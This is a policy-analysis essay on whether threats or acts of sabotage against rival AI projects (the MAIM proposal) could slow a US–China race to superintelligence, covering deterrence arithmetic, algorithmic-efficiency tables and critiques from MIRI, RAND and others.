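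States may also mislead each other on purpose. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, includes secrecy in its outline of a Chinese strategy for catching up. By hiding its strengths and weaknesses, China could make itself harder to predict and avoid a clash before it was ready. The same outline has China building clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs, which would be hard to hide. Rivals might therefore have a good idea of how much compute China had while knowing very little about how China was using it.

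Developers often can't tell how capable their own models are. MIRI points out that they have failed to predict, for example, how good their next model would be at finding software flaws, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training. *The Closing Window* adds that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI development by itself. A government might recognise the point of no return only after passing it. A foreign government, working from satellite images and intercepted messages, would know even less.

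Uncertainty about how close a rival is to superintelligence can push a frightened state to attack early. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's superintelligence would be ten times as bad for it as the war an attack would cause, that an attack would work now, and that it would be too late to attack if it waited for better evidence. On those assumptions, it should attack once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the rival is close. If its estimates were accurate, up to nine in ten attacks launched near that threshold would hit projects that were not close.

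Arnold worries that the fear would grow, since each side would know that the other was making the same calculation and might try to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause premature attacks, but argue that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, whether or not states adopt MAIM.

MIRI would rather have states set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Outsiders can count buildings and chip plants more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and the limit would take effect before most of the compute was in place. It would also stop useful AI along with dangerous AI. MIRI accepts this, but it makes the limit harder to justify to anyone who doubts the danger.

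### How better algorithms weaken a late attack

Every improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips needed to reach a given capability, and so reduces what an attacker gains by destroying chips. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. This rate is very uncertain, and it affects the value of an attack more than almost any other number.

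Suppose a dangerous capability would need 100,000 chips today. Better algorithms would reduce that in a year to about 33,000 at the slow end of the range and 1,700 at the fast end. A developer left with 10,000 chips after an attack could still reach the capability by waiting for its algorithms to improve, which would take 25 months at the slow rate and about seven at the fast one.

The next table applies the same range to an attack that ends all new supply. Ten-fold progress is included as an illustrative middle case.

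| Supply ends this long before the milestone | Delay if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Delay at 10-fold | Delay at 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 11.5 months | 6.4 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 5.7 months | 3.2 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.9 months | 1.6 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.4 months | 0.8 months |

At the fast rate, even an attack two years ahead barely meets Delaney's six-month standard. But such an attack would probably slow that rate, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The actual delays would then be longer than those in the right-hand column. They could still be short in a recursion, when AI researchers might keep finding improvements using the remaining chips.

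*The Closing Window* argues that governments that voluntarily limit compute would probably also need to restrict research to hold back AI for more than a few months. An attacker is in a weaker position, since it can destroy a rival's hardware but can't order the rival's researchers to stop work.

Waiting until after a dangerous model exists is worse still for the attacker. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but *The Closing Window* notes that a cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A country that had lost almost all its data centres could therefore still use a dangerous model for some purposes, such as planning cyberattacks. But it could not run the thousands of copies that recursive self-improvement would probably need, so destroying compute would still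 slow further research.

The targets are also likely to spread out over time. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and researchers at large companies and small groups are publishing ways to train one model across many sites. If those methods become good enough for frontier training, an attacker who waits will have to find far more sites.

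### Setting the delay against the lead

To overtake its rival, a state has to cause a delay longer than the rival's lead. Suppose the follower is six months behind, as Wildeford estimates China is, and the attack does not slow the follower itself. To draw level, the follower would have to end the leader's chip supply about seven months before the leader's milestone if algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, and more than 22 months before it at the 60-fold rate.

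Centralisation means the attack would have to come even earlier. If the leading laboratory received 5.7 times its former research compute on the day of the attack, the follower would have to act about 26 months ahead to gain six months, even at the 3.5-fold rate. China could hardly know more than two years in advance that an American laboratory was about to reach superintelligence. It would also fail the condition that the attack not slow its own progress, because it relies on some of the same chip plants.

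A state that mainly fears losing control of AI wants a delay to allow time for safety research or an agreement, and it may not care who is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see MAIM as an arrangement that would hold for some years, until states could move to one they could verify more reliably.

An attack is a poor way to start that process. According to the analysis behind the strike model, the victim would concentrate on capabilities that would protect it from another attack. With the leading projects under military control, researchers would have more time but less freedom to spend it on safety. An attacker that was still behind would have to use the delay either to keep racing, and probably lose anyway, or to force monitoring on a country determined to evade it. If it lost the race, the winner would have good reason to treat it as an enemy.

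*The Closing Window* similarly predicts that a war between the United States and China would rule out even basic talks on AI and increase the pressure on both sides to build more advanced systems. The two governments might agree that AI threatened them both but have no working channel for acting on that agreement.

Distrust alone need not prevent an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. But AI inspections would require ways to check what chips are being used for, and *The Closing Window* says the hardware for this has to advance beyond prototypes and withstand tampering by states. The two or three months gained by a late attack would probably run out before that hardware was ready.

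## Whether the threat of sabotage slows development without an attack

An attack that gains a few months is not worth the risk of war, and supporters of MAIM hope that none will be needed. They expect the threat alone to cause most of the delay, because a state that thinks its rivals will sabotage a dash for superintelligence may decide to go more slowly.

### What a threat could change

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to particular methods, above all an intelligence recursion, rather than to AI research as a whole. A developer could then avoid attack by keeping people in charge of its research and accepting slower progress. A developer that refused would have to protect its sites, which would take money and effort from its research even if no attack came. Rivals could also use the threat to demand inspections. These could slow development indirectly, by letting each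 side hold back without fearing that the other was secretly going ahead.

A threat could cause by far the longest delay by keeping a developer from fully automating its AI research. Redwood Research guesses that full automation would bring a millionfold gain in one year, which equals six years of progress at the tenfold annual growth used in earlier examples. Forgoing that gain could therefore delay the developer by up to five years, the same delay that the largest attacks cause in the strike model. The delay would be shorter if the developer used AI for most of the work and stopped just short of full autonomy.

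### Denial, punishment and mere delay

Deterrence means making an action less attractive to a rival. Deterrence by denial lowers the action's chance of success, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would probably fail. Deterrence by punishment leaves the rival worse off even if the action succeeds, for instance through economic sanctions. MIRI classes sabotage of a dangerous AI project as denial, and attacks on anything beyond that project as punishment. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, but it may deter nobody unless it makes failure almost certain.

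Some simple arithmetic shows why a threat of delay is weak denial. Let V be what a state gains by finishing its project undisturbed, H what it gains by holding back, and A what it gets if it races and a rival attacks. Holding back is the better choice only if

chance of attack > (V − H) / (V − A)

If the right-hand side exceeds 1, even an attack that was certain to happen would not deter the state. In the table, V is 100 and all the values are illustrative. An attack that ends the project leaves the state with −10, the money it wasted. An attack that only delays the project leaves the state with 40, because the state still has a 50% chance of the full prize. Punishment subtracts another 200.

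| What the rival threatens | Rival goes ahead if the state holds back (H = −50) | Holding back gains nothing (H = 0) | Both sides hold back (H = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An end to the project | Never deters | Deters above a 91% chance of attack | Above 45% |
| Delay only | Never deters | Never deters | Above 83% |
| Delay and punishment | Above 58% | Above 38% | Above 19% |

A threat of delay works only if both sides hold back, and even then the attack has to be very likely. Adding punishment makes the threat much stronger, but it also brings back the risk of war that MAIM's supporters want to reduce.

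Whether a state slows its AI development depends as much on what it expects if it holds back as on what its rival threatens. Karl Mueller of RAND makes a similar point about preventing attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state chooses between attacking and living with the status quo, so reassurance can deter it as well as threats can. Mueller's example is Japan, which found the status quo so bad in 1941 that it started a disastrous war.

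### Whether holding back is any better than an attack

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that even a credible threat might fail to deter a state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state that halts its AI development loses its programme, just as it would in an attack, so it risks little by carrying on. This is the case in the table where holding back gains nothing, and a rival would need a 91% chance of attacking and ending the project to deter the state.

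Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence first. If so, the threat of sabotage gives a state close to superintelligence a reason to speed up.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a rival determined to race, because they can steer it towards safer methods. This is a good answer to the claim that holding back sets a developer back as much as an attack would, because a developer that gives up only a recursion keeps the rest of its programme. If the slower route were worth 70 out of 100, a 50% chance of an attack that only delayed the project would be enough to make the developer choose it.

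But the dangerous method may be difficult to separate from the rest because, as MIRI points out, AI abilities tend to improve together. A company that builds a better programming model probably also gets a better AI researcher. A limit that reliably prevented a recursion might therefore have to cover much of ordinary development, and the slower route would then be worth far less than 70. It would also be worth less if the rival kept its own recursion going. Threats could still discourage the most conspicuous step, a large fleet of AI systems doing research without people, provided that both sides refrained from it.

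### The attacker's own fear

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would carry out such threats. Agreeing on when to attack is difficult, and the attacker has to fear retaliation. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would have to consider this before using even malware against an American AI project, and a missile strike would be more dangerous. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

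Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which requires a state to survive a first strike, identify the attacker and retaliate. Under MAIM, a state doesn't need to do any of these things because it acts before its rival finishes a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

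The reply rebuts some of the comparisons with nuclear deterrence but does not address the fear of retaliation. The example of the power grid even supports the critics, because if the possibility of a nuclear response has protected the grid from cyberattack, it could also protect the data centres that draw power from it.

Retaliation is much less likely after a small attack. Stokes, the former White House official who wrote the CNAS report, thinks cyber sabotage of Chinese AI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to TechRadar. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that nobody could bomb American AI sites anonymously, whereas a covert attack may be hard to trace and therefore hard to deter. He adds that an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less. A state losing the AI race might accept retaliation in kind, since it would give up a weaker AI industry to damage a stronger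 one.

The threats a rival can most easily believe are those that would delay it least. Covert damage to a training run would probably delay a rival by only days or weeks. Delaying it by years would require strikes on a scale that Mazarr considers impossible without nuclear weapons, because each country has hundreds of AI-related targets.

A threat can frighten both sides even if neither would carry it out on purpose. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, describes the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, since the fire would kill them both, but each can make an accidental fire more likely. Suppose an attack that merely delayed a project also had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war, and that the war was worth −1,000 to the victim. The value of racing and suffering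 an attack would fall from 40 to −60. A 63% chance of attack would then deter a state that gained nothing by holding back, whereas without the risk of war even a certain attack would not. But the attacker runs the same risk of war, which makes an attack less likely.

### When everything is at stake

MIRI's objection starts from the stakes described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If the winner can permanently dominate everyone else and the loser faces subjugation or destruction, a state will accept a lot of delay for a chance to win. If the prize in the earlier example were 1,000 instead of 100, a state that was attacked would still have a 50% chance of winning it, worth 500. Subtracting the 10 it wasted and the 200 of punishment leaves 290. Holding back would gain it nothing, so even certain sabotage and punishment would not deter it.

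Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would behave this way if it foresaw the whole response. It would have to pay for hardening and endure increasingly severe attacks. Refusing to negotiate would also convince its rivals that its intentions were hostile, and they could then feel justified in going further.

This is a prediction about how leaders would react. MIRI concedes that governments are often averse to risk, and that one might refuse a gamble that looked good on average if it was likely to lose a huge investment or start a conflict. But MIRI also expects fear and ambition to push some leaders to take the gamble. Nuclear history has examples of both reactions. Iraq expanded its programme after losing Osirak, while Iran has not visibly rebuilt its enrichment plants under the threat of more bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's programme. But Iran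 could not threaten nuclear retaliation, so its apparent restraint is weak evidence of what the United States or China would do.

### Delaney's 25% estimate

Delaney estimates the probability that the argument holds for the case where China tries to hold back the United States. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of three premises, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

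| Premise | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | A small American lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | China's nuclear weapons might still deter the United States |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China could not rely on American promises of restraint | China would fear escalation, or hope to catch up quickly |
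| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Hawks might prevail, or work might continue in hardened sites |

The product, about 25%, is Delaney's estimate of the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months, and perhaps by much more. Delaney chose the separate probabilities by judging arguments collected from the literature, without a model or data. Lowering each probability by ten percentage points would give 15%, and raising each by ten would give 39%.

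Delaney's definitions of the premises also make the result look too low. The second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the first two are enough for a delay, and their probabilities multiply to 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States is delayed and then also backs down.

However, 60% seems too high for the second premise. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions starts with cyberattacks and ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. The more severe actions are much less likely, but the milder ones would probably cause too little delay. A six-month delay would take either a long covert campaign that kept succeeding or something close to war. With 30% for the second premise, the chance of the delay falls to 21%, and the chance that the United States also backs down falls to 13%.

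None of these figures is the chance that a threat alone would work, because the second premise requires actual attacks. Delaney discusses the threat separately but gives no number for it. If Washington thought China would attack and the United States would have to back down, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not visibly.

### Living with sabotage

In the war games that MIRI cites, however, both sides kept racing, though more slowly, under frequent sabotage, so the threat of it evidently did not persuade them to stop. MIRI's author had not seen even military strikes halt AI development in a game.

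MIRI doesn't report how much the projects slowed, and any figure would mainly reflect the organisers' assumptions. The players' choices are slightly better evidence, but the players didn't risk losing real data centres or starting a real war. The exercises make it seem plausible that governments would keep racing despite sabotage, but they don't show that governments would do so.

If the leader needs 18 more months to reach superintelligence and the follower needs 24, and sabotage slows both by 10%, they would finish in 20 months and just under 27. Superintelligence would first arrive two months later, and the leader would still be ahead by slightly more than six months. Each side would have lost time without improving its position, which gives them a reason to negotiate.

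Either side could instead try to escape by moving its work to a hardened site. If a project has T months of work left and sabotage cuts its speed by a fraction x, escaping saves time when the move costs less than

T × x / (1 − x) months

If a project has 18 months of work left and sabotage slows it by 10%, moving saves time only if the move takes less than two months, so the project would probably stay where it is. If sabotage slows it by 50%, any move shorter than 18 months saves time. The formula assumes that the new site stops the sabotage completely and is as productive as the old one. Heavy sabotage therefore gives a project's owner good reason to hide it when years of work remain, while light sabotage of a nearly finished project can go on slowing both sides.

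### How much security a threat can tolerate

Barnett and Scher describe a narrow range of security in which threats of sabotage could keep working. Projects would have to be secure enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival governments to see their progress and interfere. On RAND's five-level scale, that means reaching level 3 but not level 5. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose level 5 security.

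A developer would find it hard to stay in that range, because a weakness that allows foreign sabotage can also allow foreign theft. A leader that left its weights exposed to reassure its rivals could lose its lead in a day if a rival stole them. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that deliberate vulnerability would also be difficult to arrange in the United States, because private companies own most of the AI industry and many parts of it have backups.

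Hardening sites is unattractive because, as Mueller points out, the owner pays most of the cost in advance, and protecting some sites may achieve little if the attacker can choose others. A threat could therefore slow a developer while it hardened its sites. Once they were secure, the slowdown from sabotage would largely end, and rivals would know less about what was happening inside.

Inspections would provide that knowledge without requiring weak security, but a state can't easily get them by making threats. MIRI considers this plan circular, because a rival would have to threaten sabotage whenever a project crossed some limit, yet it couldn't tell whether the project had crossed it without the inspections it was trying to get. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but states tend to resist blackmail, and inspections won that way would be hard to trust. Hendrycks and Khoja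 expect states to start with spying and move to formal verification later, since they would have little reason to accept inspectors without some pressure. That sequence is possible if spies can see enough at the start, but it is much less likely if the project has already moved underground.

### Whether threats are slowing anyone yet

By late 2026 there was little sign that fear of sabotage was slowing AI development in the United States or China. Kluth, writing in September, quoted President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins" and described both governments as unwilling to slow down, the United States because it believes it is narrowly ahead and China because it is slightly behind. Mazarr finds that neither side yet thinks the way MAIM predicts, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition.

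Hendrycks and Khoja note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect attitudes to change in a similar way as security officials grasp what superintelligence would mean. Stokes's proposals show that some analysts already think this way, but he no longer speaks for the American government. The Chinese reaction equated sabotage with terrorism and gave no sign that Beijing would accept it as a normal part of competition.

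Newer work from RAND proposes removing the threat of sabotage rather than refining it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each disperses, hides and hardens its own so that an attack would fail anyway. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, and states that its strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. If governments followed this advice, the cost of protection might still slow development somewhat, but they would have less reason to hold back for fear of attack.

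Any slowdown that threats caused would be hard to recognise. Delaney notes that an American government that gave in to Chinese pressure could present its decision as a response to its own worries about safety. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 don't appear to be hidden concessions, since the companies made the decisions themselves and gave detailed safety and security reasons. A later pause ordered by a government would be much harder to interpret.
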